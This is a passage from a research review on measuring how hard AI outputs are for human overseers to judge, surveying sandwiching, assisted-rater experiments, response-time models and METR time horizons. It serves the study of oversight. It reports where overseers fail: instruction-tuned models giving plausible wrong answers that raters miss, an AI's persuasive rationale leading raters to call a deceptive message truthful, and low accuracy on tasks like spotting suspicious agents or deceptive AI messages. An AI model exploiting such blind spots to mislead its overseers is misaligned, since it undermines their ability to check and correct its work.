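An experiment with an answer key can show how often overseers are right and on which items, so it can find a reliability limit that ratings alone cannot. Most of these experiments also give some participants help from an AI model to test whether they can then judge harder items. Some experiments measure difficulty, at least roughly, while others just use a task that participants are likely to find hard.

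### Sandwiching

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching" an AI model between two groups of people. The model is better at some task than the non-experts in one group but worse than the experts in the other. The non-experts try to get correct answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then assess how well they did. The non-experts are in much the same position as people who oversee a system more capable than themselves, except that in the experiment the experts know the right answers.

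*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a first, simplified test. It used two sets of multiple-choice questions with existing answer keys. MMLU's questions come largely from practice exams, many in specialist subjects, and QuALITY's questions are about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little to read the story. They could question an AI chat assistant however they liked.

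| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone (best method) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the assistant did better than people alone or the AI alone. The experiment was small, with four participants per task answering 100 questions in each condition. Each task started with five participants, but Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each because they scored 84% and 89% without help, which broke the assumption that participants lack the necessary skill. The experiment therefore can't show whether help improves or harms the judgement of skilled overseers. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers rarely do. However, their accuracy rose by only 0.7 percentage points on average between the first and second halves of the assisted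 questions.

Help also made people more confident, raising their average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%. The participants' combined answer reached the highest possible confidence on 84 MMLU questions, and about one in five of those answers was wrong.

Bowman and colleagues chose tasks they assumed were difficult and reported an average for each. A higher average could mean that the assistant helped people judge harder questions, or only that people copied its answers when they were stuck. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and suspect that copying explains part of the gain on MMLU. Participants were most accurate when they had not consulted the model, and they sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. This is consistent with copying, if people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the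 model on the rest, but it isn't proof, because people presumably ask more about questions they find hard.

Participants could have gained about 18 points by deferring to the model, without catching any of its errors. With four options per question, people who know 43% of the answers and guess the rest will score 57.2%. The model, asked directly, was also right 57.2% of the time. If people kept the answers they knew and copied the model on everything else, they would score 75.6%, almost exactly the observed 75.4%, assuming the model does as well on questions people can't answer as on the others. It probably does worse on them, so the participants probably contributed something more than deference.

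If people defer in this way, their own reliability limit has not changed, and beyond it their accuracy is the model's accuracy. On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy, which makes sense because nobody could know the answers without the story.

Recchia and colleagues also ran a new experiment in which 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 about specialist questions with two possible answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people using it. When people also saw the model's arguments for both answers, they were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

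### Checking errors at each level of difficulty

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, treated difficulty as a separate variable across five kinds of question: additions, anagrams, geography, science, and edits to a text, such as shortening the talks in a conference schedule. In a first survey, people estimated how likely others were to fail at particular questions. The researchers used these estimates to convert simple features, such as the number of letters in an anagram, into a difficulty score from 0 to 100, which represents the expected failure rate of an average person. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scores 50.

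In a second survey, people looked at answers from language models and marked each as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure. Zhou and colleagues then plotted how often people mistook wrong answers for right ones at each level of difficulty. They hoped to find a safe region at the easy end, where the models seldom erred and people caught the errors that remained. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. On the other three kinds of question, people accepted too many wrong answers even when the questions were easy. When questions were hard, people could recognise this but did not become correspondingly more suspicious of the answers.

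This comes close to a difficulty map, but the scale measures how hard people expect it to be to answer a question, not to check an answer. Unscrambling "ngiotuq" into "quoting" takes some thought, but anyone can check in seconds that the letters match. Naming the largest city within 98 km of Altea, Spain, is hard without a map, and so is checking the answer.

The plotted error depends on both the models and the people. A wrong answer gets through only if the model makes a mistake and the person misses it, so a low point on the curve can mean that people checked carefully or that the models made few mistakes. To isolate how hard the answers are to judge, an analyst would need the share of wrong answers that people accepted at each level.

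The participants were mostly non-experts and had no AI help. The models date from 2020 to 2023 and were far weaker than today's, but one trend among them affects any overseer. Early models often failed to give a usable answer to a hard question, which is easy to spot. Later models, which developers had trained to follow instructions and often to satisfy human raters, gave plausible wrong answers instead. That training made the models more accurate overall but made their remaining failures harder to notice.

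### AI help and the AI's own errors

Shi and colleagues tested AI help on a much larger scale, with 3,957 items from eight datasets in six domains. They recruited 416 online workers, who gave 35,613 judgements in three conditions. In the first, raters had no AI help. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash broke the problem into subtasks, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's verdict.

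The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 3,163 items that Shi and colleagues held back for testing.

| Dataset | What the rater decides | No help | Candidate answers | Subtasks | Sonnet alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgent | Should a household robot do this task or refuse? | 85 | 83 | 84 | 78 |
| FACTS | The answer to a factual question that needs a web search | 80 | 53 | 77 | 81 |
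| CulturalBench | Which statements about a culture are true? | 71 | 72 | 73 | 73 |
| SHADE-Arena | Did an AI agent behave suspiciously? | 61 | 66 | 72 | 69 |
| Liar's Bench | Is an AI's last message deceptive? | 47 | 42 | 48 | 47 |
| Attune | Which of two replies did a user prefer? | 46 | 50 | 45 | 53 |
| BBEH-Safety | The answer to a reasoning puzzle | 40 | 42 | 48 | 49 |
| Diff-Aware | When do law or medicine treat groups differently? | 38 | 69 | 72 | 84 |

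If an organisation required 80% accuracy, unassisted committees would meet the standard only on the first two kinds of task. On Liar's Bench, which asks a yes-or-no question, they did no better than chance. Taking the majority answer of three people raised accuracy there only from 46% to 47%, compared with a rise from 60% to 71% on CulturalBench. These accuracy levels should not be read as typical of everyday oversight, because Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. They rejected several tests for spotting sabotage because the model already had nearly perfect scores on them.

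Across all 3,957 items, unassisted committees were right on 62.5% and Sonnet on 65.3%. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%.

Help changed the overall accuracy of the committees very little, to 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But it changed which items they got wrong:

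| | Items the AI got wrong | Items the AI got right |
|---|---|---|
| No help (compared with Sonnet) | 36.7% | 76% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 20.6% | 84% |
| No help (compared with Gemini) | 36.2% | 78% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 21.8% | 89% |

People with help became more accurate where the AI was already right and much less accurate where it was wrong. In log-odds, candidate answers raised the committees' performance by about 0.5 on the items Sonnet got right and lowered it by about 0.8 on those it got wrong. A single change in ability, which would move the reliability limit up or down the scale, can't describe this, because the help made some items easier to judge and others harder. Estimates of where unassisted overseers are reliable would therefore be misleading for assisted ones.

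In SafeAgent, raters' accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. With candidate answers, the share of unsafe plans they let through nearly doubled, from 10.3% to 18.8%. They also accepted more of the safe plans, so some of the drop in accuracy may reflect a shift in bias towards acceptance rather than a loss of sensitivity. Separating the two would require the rates for safe plans.

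Shi and colleagues ran the conditions in these comparisons as separate studies and cannot establish that they assigned people to them at random. Some of the groups were also small, and eleven people supplied all the unassisted judgements on SafeAgent. A difference in general ability between the groups is still unlikely to explain the main result, since a weaker group should do worse on both kinds of item, not worse on one and better on the other. A more serious possibility is that some raters looked things up or used AI themselves. As far as Shi and colleagues could tell, only the SafeAgent instructions prohibited outside help.

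The drop on FACTS from 80% to 53% when raters saw candidate answers may have a more specific cause. The Sonnet that scored 81% alone could search the web, but the Sonnet that wrote the candidate answers could not. Raters may have trusted a poorly informed assistant instead of searching for themselves. On FACTS and CulturalBench, "items the AI got wrong" therefore means items missed by a better-equipped version of the model than the one the raters saw.

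The candidate answers were meant to make people compare alternatives. When the model's preferred candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the right one on Liar's Bench, and 16% on Attune, even though they couldn't see which candidate the model preferred. In one conversation, an assistant gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters recognised the second message as deceptive, but two of the three who saw Sonnet's candidates accepted its rationale that the message was truthful.

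On CulturalBench, raters mostly reviewed Gemini's work, although the subtasks were meant to give them the parts where its confidence was low. Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. Subtasks could also cause new errors. One FACTS question asked for a Danish film director whose year of birth had to fit two clues. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the three raters saw only its intermediate steps. Each rater started from a different pre-filled fact and arrived at a different wrong director.

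Shi and colleagues then tried to keep the good human judgements by using measures of confidence to choose, item by item, between the committee's answer and the AI's. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, model, form of help and confidence measure. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources alone. The committee could correct the AI on some items, but the confidence measures did not reliably identify those items. With Gemini and unassisted committees, one fitted rule always chose the AI's answer and missed all 418 items on which the committee could have corrected it.

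### What three ratings per item allow

Shi and colleagues measured accuracy by dataset but did not fit an item response model, so the judging difficulty of their items is still unknown. Three ratings are too few to place a single item but enough to place kinds of item. Even SHADE-Arena, the smallest dataset with 106 items, would give an average difficulty with a standard error of about 0.15 logits under the best-case Rasch assumptions, or 0.22 with a guessing floor of one half. (Both figures treat the raters' abilities as known and assume that item difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.)

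Only some datasets have enough judgements per rater to estimate individual overseers' limits. The 11 unassisted SafeAgent raters judged about 175 items each on average, which is plenty. On SHADE-Arena, 68 raters made 318 judgements in total, fewer than five each on average, so an analyst could estimate a typical rater's limit but could learn almost nothing about any one rater's.

The design is better suited to measuring how help affects difficulty. All three conditions used the same items, but within a dataset each person took part in only one condition. If help made every item easier by the same amount, an analyst could not distinguish that from a more able group of raters, but could still test whether help made some kinds of item easier relative to others. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning, and exam boards look for it when a question seems unusually hard for one group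 of candidates. Here the groups would be assisted and unassisted raters, and the obvious comparison is between items the AI got right and items it got wrong.

In live use nobody knows which items those are, so a usable map needs features that people can see beforehand. In CulturalBench, where raters mark each of four statements true or false, one such feature is how many statements Sonnet marks true. Among the questions that only Sonnet or only the committee got right, the committee was right 96 times and Sonnet 23 when Sonnet had marked more than one statement true. When Sonnet had marked exactly one, it was right 133 times and the committee 20. This strong pattern partly reflects how the dataset was built. All but 86 of the 1,227 questions have exactly one true statement, so a model that marks two is nearly always wrong.

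More general predictors do less well. Using an earlier collection of items, Shi and colleagues trained a small model to predict whether a person would answer correctly. Given two items from a dataset, one that a person got right and one that a person got wrong, the model ranked them in the right order about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The attempt to predict from the text of news summaries which ones people find easy and AI judges find hard was roughly as weak. Improving either kind of predictor will need more data, and Shi and colleagues have not released the human ratings.

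### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

Raters in these experiments mostly had a few minutes per item. Perhaps they would catch more errors with more time and access to outside sources. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants first estimated how likely each was to be correct. They then saw an answer and argument from GPT-4, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of researching the question online without AI, they gave a final estimate. Half of them also received six AI-written suggestions for what to look into.

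People with the suggestions answered 73% of questions correctly and people without them 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 answered 75% correctly. Each participant did roughly 16 hours of research and was, on average, no more accurate than someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer without checking it.

After the research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Someone who weighs evidence correctly should, on average, lose confidence in a wrong answer as they learn more. The research had some value, because participants' confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

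The participants' notes suggest why. Many treated a failure to find anything against the AI's answer as support for it. One concluded that the AI was correct because no information "specifically disputed" its answer. That inference is weak in a specialist subject, because a non-expert may read the decisive rule without seeing that it applies. The suggestions were of little help, since experts judged that only 39% of those for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

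Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The experiment supports that explanation but cannot rule out another, because everyone who did the research had first seen GPT-4's answer. Easily found web pages may suggest wrong answers to these 12 questions, in which case people who had not seen GPT-4's answer would also have gone wrong. A third group that researched the questions before seeing any AI answer would settle which explanation is right.

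This experiment also measured difficulty, as a by-product. Its statistical model gave each question and each participant a separate effect on the log-odds that people assigned to the correct answer. The question effects had a standard deviation of 0.85 and the participant effects 0.29, so the log-odds varied about three times as much between questions as between participants. The subject of the question added almost nothing once the model allowed for differences between individual questions. This is weak evidence because there were only four subjects, but it is a reason not to divide tasks only by field when mapping where oversight is unreliable. The question effects combine how hard a question is to judge with whether GPT-4 happened to mislead people about it, because the statistical model had no term for the AI being wrong.

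### Whether explanations help

An AI's explanation could help an overseer find the faulty step, or it could make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a way to tell which. A rater first judges the AI's answer without the explanation, and then, in a separate test, a rater judges the answer with it. Zhu and colleagues sort the items into four groups by whether the AI's answer was right and whether the first verdict was right. They then calculate how often the verdict with the explanation is right in each group, and average the four rates with equal weight.

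Because the weights are equal, someone who accepts every answer scores only 50%, however often the AI is right. The first verdict also gives a crude measure of judging difficulty, since it separates items that raters can judge without the explanation from items that they can't. This measure is noisy because a rater who slips on an item by chance will often get it right at the second attempt, which will look like an effect of the explanation.

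In the study's human experiment, 19 students judged solutions to 40 competition-level mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. Each figure rests on 152 judgements, so the 2.7-point gap could easily be chance, and the safest reading is that the explanations did not clearly help these students. The students had passed a screening test and could often check the answer themselves in the three or four minutes allowed. Less able overseers might benefit more from explanations, or be more easily misled by them.

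The sorting by difficulty did not work well for people. Zhu and colleagues chose the 40 problems using the verdicts of AI raters that had to answer immediately, without reasoning. Those raters were right on only 55% of the answers, and their verdicts barely agreed with the students' (a kappa of 0.065). Half the problems counted as hard because they were hard for those raters. The difficulty groups therefore cannot show whether explanations helped the students on problems the students found hard.

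Zhu and colleagues used AI raters for everything else. They tracked two small language models through training and found that the models became much more accurate, while the usefulness of their explanations hardly changed. Sometimes the explanations became less useful for catching wrong answers. After one model, Tulu 3.1, was trained on examples of good responses, AI raters who saw its explanations rejected 72% of the wrong answers to school mathematics problems that raters had accepted without them. After further training on preferences between responses, they rejected only 60%. More accurate models also tended to give explanations that were less useful for spotting errors.

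Zhu and colleagues suggest that training on preferences makes every explanation more fluent, including those for wrong answers, and so removes the clues that raters rely on. That would fit what Zhou and colleagues saw in an earlier generation of models. A simpler possibility is that a better model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining errors fall on harder questions, where any rater would struggle to judge any explanation. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show raters explanations of differing fluency for the same wrong answers.

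Rewriting explanations in simpler, more formal or more structured language did not reliably help AI raters, and on school mathematics it made the raters perform worse. Adding new information to the explanations did help. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues had a model compare an answer with several alternative attempts at the same problem and point out where they disagreed, which raised the measure by 2 to 8 percentage points. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and flagged the doubtful ones, which raised it by 3 to 9 points. The second method needs a trustworthy checker, which an overseer of the most capable systems may not have.

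Shi and colleagues draw a similar lesson from earlier work by Jain and colleagues, in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. Shi and colleagues also suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice, but they have not tested either idea on their own items. Zhu and colleagues have not tested their rewritten explanations on people.

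## What time and effort reveal about difficulty

Software that collects verdicts can also record how long each one took, with almost no extra work. Response time is the most common *effort signal*, a record of how much work someone put into an item. Others are the number of pages a reviewer opened and how difficult the reviewer found the item.

Testing organisations use response times to learn more about test items and the people answering them, assuming those people are trying. They also use response times to detect answers given without effort.

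### Modelling time together with accuracy

A long response time can mean that the item takes a lot of work or that the person is slow. The standard model for separating the two comes from van der Linden (2007), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*, an article that first appeared as a 2005 research report. For person j and item i,

ln T_ij = β_i − τ_j + ε_ij.

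T_ij is the response time, β_i is the item's time demand, τ_j is the person's speed, and ε_ij is random variation with a standard deviation of 1/α_i. The model uses the logarithm because response times cannot fall below zero but can be very long.

Suppose a reviewer of average speed (τ = 0) typically takes 120 seconds on a patch, and α = 2. About 95% of that reviewer's times will fall between 45 and 320 seconds, so a verdict after 30 seconds would be very unusual. A faster reviewer, with τ = 0.5, typically takes 73 seconds, and about 95% of their times fall between 27 and 194 seconds, so a 30-second verdict is within their usual range.

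The full model combines this equation with an item response model for accuracy. It also estimates how ability and speed vary together across people, and how difficulty and time demand vary together across items, so response times can improve the estimate of an item's difficulty. In one computerised test that van der Linden cites, difficulty and time demand correlated at 0.65. Suppose the same were true of patches, whose difficulties have a standard deviation of 1. Under the best-case Rasch assumptions, three verdicts would leave a standard error of 0.76 in a patch's difficulty. Knowing the patch's time demand as well would reduce that to 0.63, as would three more verdicts.

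The correlation between time and difficulty may be much weaker for AI outputs. A wrong patch with a convincing explanation takes little time to judge, yet few people judge it correctly. In a dataset with many such patches, the correlation could even be negative.

The model assumes that each person works at a constant speed. It also assumes that, given a person's speed and ability, the time they take on an item does not help predict whether they get it right. A reviewer who reads some patches carefully and skims others violates both assumptions.

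Analysts also need to distinguish differences between people from changes within one person. In *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* (2009), van der Linden notes that correct answers were faster than incorrect ones in several studies of tests, while in laboratory experiments people consistently become more accurate when they slow down. These findings are compatible because able people may be both quick and accurate. If an organisation's fastest reviewers are also its best, it should not conclude that the others would reach better verdicts if told to hurry.

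### Removing careless verdicts

Some verdicts come too quickly for the person to have read the item. Wise and Kong proposed an index of this in 2005, which *Response Time Effort*, a testing vendor's guide, defines for a test of K items:

RTE_j = (1/K) Σ s_ij, where s_ij is 1 if person j's time on item i exceeds a minimum, and 0 otherwise.

A reviewer who spends longer than the minimum on 45 of 50 patches has a response-time effort of 0.90.

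This index measures people's effort. To keep careless answers from distorting the items' estimated difficulties, Wise and DeMars introduced the effort-moderated model in *An Application of Item Response Time* (2006). It uses the three-parameter model for answers that took long enough and a fixed chance rate, g, for the rest:

P = s_ij[c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))] + (1 − s_ij)g.

When s_ij is 0, neither ability nor difficulty appears in the formula, so the answer has no effect on the estimate of either.

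Suppose 40 reviewers of average ability (θ = 0) judge a patch that has a discrimination of 1 and a guessing floor of 0.5. Thirty of them read it, and 24 of those are right. The other ten click within a few seconds. The estimated difficulty depends on how analysts treat those ten:

| Treatment of the ten quick verdicts | Accuracy | Estimated difficulty b |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the effort-moderated model | 80% | −0.41 |
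| Counted, with five right by luck | 72.5% | 0.20 |
| Counted, all accepting a sound patch | 85% | −0.85 |
| Counted, all accepting a flawed patch | 60% | 1.39 |

The last two rows are probably the most realistic for oversight, since a hurried reviewer is likely to approve. Quick approvals make sound patches look easier to judge than they are and flawed ones look harder.

The minimum time has to suit the item, since ten seconds may be enough for a one-line patch but not for one that changes 30 files. The method also treats effort as all or nothing, so a reviewer who skims a long patch for a minute may count as making a full effort. Wise and Gao (2017), in *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests*, note that response-time effort is meant for multiple-choice questions that people must answer before moving on. Code reviewers often leave a patch and return to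 it later, or write comments instead of choosing an option.

### Why a quick verdict is ambiguous

Even a conscientious person may decide quickly, either because a question is easy or because it is so hard that more time wouldn't help. Masís, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making*, give the example of a quiz that rewards each correct answer. If you know the subject, it is worth spending some time on each question. If you know nothing about it, the best strategy is to guess as quickly as possible so that you can answer more questions.

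They analyse this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold and then decides. A higher threshold makes decisions slower but more accurate. For any given quality of evidence, one threshold produces the most correct answers per minute. If each item also takes a minute of fixed overhead, such as loading the next patch, the model implies these decision times:

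| Accuracy at the best threshold | Best decision time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 2.6 seconds |
| 90% | 10 seconds |
| 80% | 11 seconds |
| 70% | 9 seconds |
| 55% | 2.8 seconds |
| 51% | 0.6 seconds |

A decision made in about three seconds could therefore come from someone who is almost certainly right or only slightly more accurate than chance.

This calculation assumes that a wrong answer costs nothing except the missed reward, which is unrealistic for oversight. But the ambiguity remains when errors are expensive. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who looks for a single possible defect in an AI's draft. If the defect is there, the reviewer takes κ minutes to find it on average. The draft has a defect with probability q, a missed defect costs c minutes of later work, and repairing one during review costs R minutes. The checking time that minimises the total expected cost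 is

V = κ ln(q(c − R)/κ),

or zero when the formula gives a negative number.

Suppose q is 10%, c is 600 minutes and R is 10 minutes. If defects take 2.7 minutes to find on average, the best checking time is about 8 minutes, and the reviewer catches 95% of them. If they take 50 minutes, the best checking time is still about 8 minutes, but the reviewer catches only 15%. If they take more than 59 minutes, checking isn't worth doing.

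A reviewer's trust in the AI also affects how long they spend checking. For defects that take five minutes to find, this reviewer should check for about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts are defective but for less than one minute if 1% are. So if review times drop after an AI system is updated, its work may have become easier to check, or reviewers may only expect fewer errors.

UK AISI's research agenda includes the open question of whether people follow the efficient strategy when they judge AI outputs. Masís and colleagues studied rats, which came close to the best trade-off once trained. While learning, the rats took longer to decide than they would have under the efficient strategy. They earned fewer rewards at first, but the slower decisions helped them learn faster. A newly hired reviewer may therefore take a long time partly because they are still learning.

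Accuracy resolves much of the ambiguity in quick verdicts. If quick verdicts on a kind of item are nearly always right, items of that kind are easy. If they are right about half the time, analysts can check how people who spent longer on the same items did. If those people did better, that suggests the quick reviewers were careless, while equally poor results suggest the items are too hard for the whole group.

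Without an answer key, confidence ratings can partly substitute for accuracy, because people who are guessing often know they are. The ratings fail for persuasive errors, which people accept quickly and confidently. An item with such an error looks the same as an easy one in the time and confidence data.

### Reading time and accuracy

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) shows how time and accuracy can be read together when people judge AI-assisted writing. Tabach had 21 people write short opinion pieces with access to an AI chatbot, after warning some of them that a detection tool would scan their work. In 1,999 comparisons, 251 judges saw a warned writer's piece alongside an unwarned writer's and chose which one "was written by a human". They picked the warned writer's piece 54.1% of the time.

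Judges favoured the warned writer in 48.4% of the fastest quarter of responses, those under 10.6 seconds, which is close to chance. The figure was between 55% and 57% in each of the three slower quarters, so taking even longer made little difference. Judges had to wait ten seconds before choosing, so if the clock started when the texts appeared, they made the fastest quarter of choices within 0.6 seconds of being allowed to. Slower judges did better with texts from the same small pool, so carelessness is a more likely explanation for the near-chance result than texts that were too difficult to judge.

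Tabach did not assign reading times, however, so judges who read for longer may have been more able or more interested. The comparison also had no true answer key, because both writers could use AI. A choice counted as "right" if the judge picked the writer who had received the warning. One warned participant, whose pieces judges picked especially often, had not used the chatbot.

The study recorded a second effort signal, whether judges opened the full text instead of relying on a 150-word preview. In 76% of comparisons they opened neither text. In the only 92 comparisons where they opened exactly one, they picked the warned writer 64% of the time, compared with about 54% when they opened both. Tabach warns that the difference may be noise. In this small study, time was useful for spotting people who had not read the texts, but not for ranking the texts by difficulty.

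### Decision times without an answer key

Response times are most tempting as a measure of difficulty when the correct answers are unknown. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, tested them on content moderation. In the study, 1,854 people each judged 15 pairs of invented social media posts, choosing the post in each pair that was more likely to violate a hate speech policy. Six AI reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, judged the same pairs. Davidson compared people's response times with the length of the models' reasoning.

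Davidson varied difficulty by changing the offensive terms in pairs of posts. The choice is easy if only one post contains a racist slur, but if both contain the same slur, people have to weigh other details, such as the topic and the replies. People took 31% longer when the terms were the same, and the models' reasoning was 51% to 306% longer. The analysis adjusted for each person's usual speed, much as van der Linden's model does.

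For single decisions, people's response times and the models' reasoning lengths correlated at only 0.15 to 0.19. Most of the variation in one person's time on one pair was unrelated to the features Davidson varied. After averaging over the 28 combinations of offensive terms, the correlation was 0.85 to 0.93. Grouping the pairs at random did not produce this increase, so the agreement reflects real differences between kinds of decision. Response times, like a handful of verdicts, are much more informative about kinds of item than about single items.

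Slurs were the main clue in this experiment, and when neither post contained one, people took about 69% longer than on the easiest pairs rather than guessing quickly. This does not settle UK AISI's question, because the posts still differed in other ways that gave people some basis for choosing.

A long time in this experiment may also mean that either choice was defensible, not that people were likely to be wrong. On the 20% of pairs where a model reasoned longest, it chose the same post as the person 51% to 63% of the time, compared with 75% to 95% where it reasoned least. Only one person judged each pair, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have agreed with each other.

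### When raters avoid hard items

Davidson's participants had to answer every question, but volunteers can skip the hard ones. In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) suspect that volunteers do this on the social network X. Its Community Notes program lets users write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. A note becomes public only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

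Wack and colleagues collected 2,250 vaccine posts for which someone had proposed a note, then surveyed 382 people about how hard the claims would be to fact-check. Of the posts rated hardest to check, 5.0% received a public note, compared with 9.3% of those rated easiest.

Users proposed about as many notes for hard posts as for easy ones, but the most popular note received about 25 fewer ratings on the hardest posts than on the easiest. Most of the drop was in "helpful" ratings, while the number of "not helpful" ratings did not clearly change. Wack and colleagues conclude that raters avoided hard posts rather than disagreeing about them.

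Wack and colleagues did not observe anyone deciding to skip a note, so effort avoidance is an inference. Notes on hard posts contained fewer links, and raters were more likely to mark them as incomplete, so some may have deserved to fail. The hard claims may also have been true more often. Wack and colleagues tested this with an AI fact-checker, which did not find harder claims significantly more likely to be true. The fact-checker took an average of 77 seconds on the hardest third of posts and 66 on the easiest.

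The measure of difficulty was also weak, because the two people who rated each post barely agreed (an intraclass correlation of 0.075). If the disagreement is random noise, the true relationship between difficulty and missing notes is probably stronger than the measured one. But people also rated claims they found believable as harder to check, so the ratings partly measure how plausible a claim sounds. This link between plausibility and difficulty may be the more important result for oversight. Posts that were both plausible and hard to check received notes only 4.6% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the easiest posts to check.

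Skipping can also make hard items look easy. Suppose 20 reviewers are asked to judge a patch. Ten know the subject and would be right 90% of the time, while the other ten would guess and be right half the time. If the second ten skip it, the recorded accuracy is 90% instead of the 70% the whole group would have scored. An item response model can correct for this only if the first ten reviewers' answers to other items show that they are unusually able. A reviewing system should therefore record who saw an item and skipped it, as well as who judged it.

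### AI reviewers with more or less effort

Researchers can directly control much of an AI reviewer's effort with a setting or an instruction. For this reason, and because AI reviewers do not get bored, results from them are not evidence about people.

Lijo's October 2026 experiment gave an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, short financial briefs drafted by another AI. Each brief contained nine figures from company filings, and Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of them. He varied how many times the reviewer could look up figures in the filings. The reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. An estimate of judging difficulty for such an error would mean little unless it stated how many lookups the reviewer had.

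In another part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts contained errors, but Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer then made about seven fewer lookups per brief than when it knew the true rate, and left a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs instead of none. It corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, so it failed only when it didn't look up such a line.

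Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written patches at low, medium and high effort. According to the answer key, 55 patches were wrong.

| Model | Wrong patches accepted: low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Sonnet | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Haiku | 78% | 64% | 51% |

Opus caught more of the wrong patches at higher effort, while rejecting two of the 35 correct patches at every level. Its sensitivity, d′, therefore rose from about 1.1 at low effort to 1.7 at high effort, with nearly all of that gain between low and medium. Even at high effort, Opus accepted almost half of the wrong patches.

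Shen and colleagues used an AI model to check the answer key. It flagged 32 of the 55 patches marked wrong because the original bug report may not require what the failing test checks. Without those 32 patches, there is no longer clear evidence that high effort beats low effort for any of the models. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes an AI code-review tool.

### Completion time as a difficulty scale

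METR, the nonprofit that asked maintainers to review AI-written patches, also uses time to measure how hard tasks are for AI agents. It records or estimates how long skilled people take to complete each task, then fits a curve for each AI model:

P(success) = σ(a(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here t is the human completion time and h is the agent's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is the two-parameter item response model with the logarithm of completion time in place of estimated difficulty. If a = 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks and 27% of four-hour tasks.

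When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model it tested had a horizon of about 50 minutes. By February 2026, METR's highest estimate was more than ten hours, though this was very uncertain because it had few tasks long enough to challenge the strongest models. Models have improved since then, so the scale needs even longer tasks.

An advantage of measuring difficulty in hours is that an hour means the same thing in every study, whereas the zero point of a logit scale depends on who took part. But a task can take a long time without being difficult. Van der Linden gives the example of two sums, one that adds two three-digit numbers and another that adds the same numbers and two two-digit numbers. The second takes longer, but anyone who can do the first can probably do the second.

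Completion time is an even weaker guide to how hard the result is to judge, since judging can be much easier or much harder than doing the task. Lijo cites figures from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, in which experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an output. Even if reviewing always took 27% as long as doing the task, that ratio would not measure how often reviewers reach the right verdict.

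A more basic problem is that completion time is measured per task, even though outputs for the same task can differ in how hard they are to judge. Suppose two agents attempt the same four-hour task. One writes a program that crashes immediately, and the other writes one that fails only when two people use it at the same time. Both outputs get the same value on METR's scale, but almost any reviewer would reject the first and many would accept the second.

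A time scale for oversight would have to measure how long a competent reviewer needs to judge a given output correctly. Building one requires an answer key, and the scale can't assign a time to an output that reviewers misjudge no matter how long they spend on it.

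## Tasks no one has reliably judged

Estimating how hard an item is to judge normally requires verdicts from several overseers and an answer key to mark them against. A newly submitted patch has neither, and for some work, such as a research argument at the edge of a field, there may be nobody who can supply a key. Yet these are the items for which an organisation most wants to know whether its reviewers are reliable. Analysts can try to predict the difficulty of such items from others that people have already judged, or they can try to extend the answer key to cover them.

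### Predicting difficulty from features

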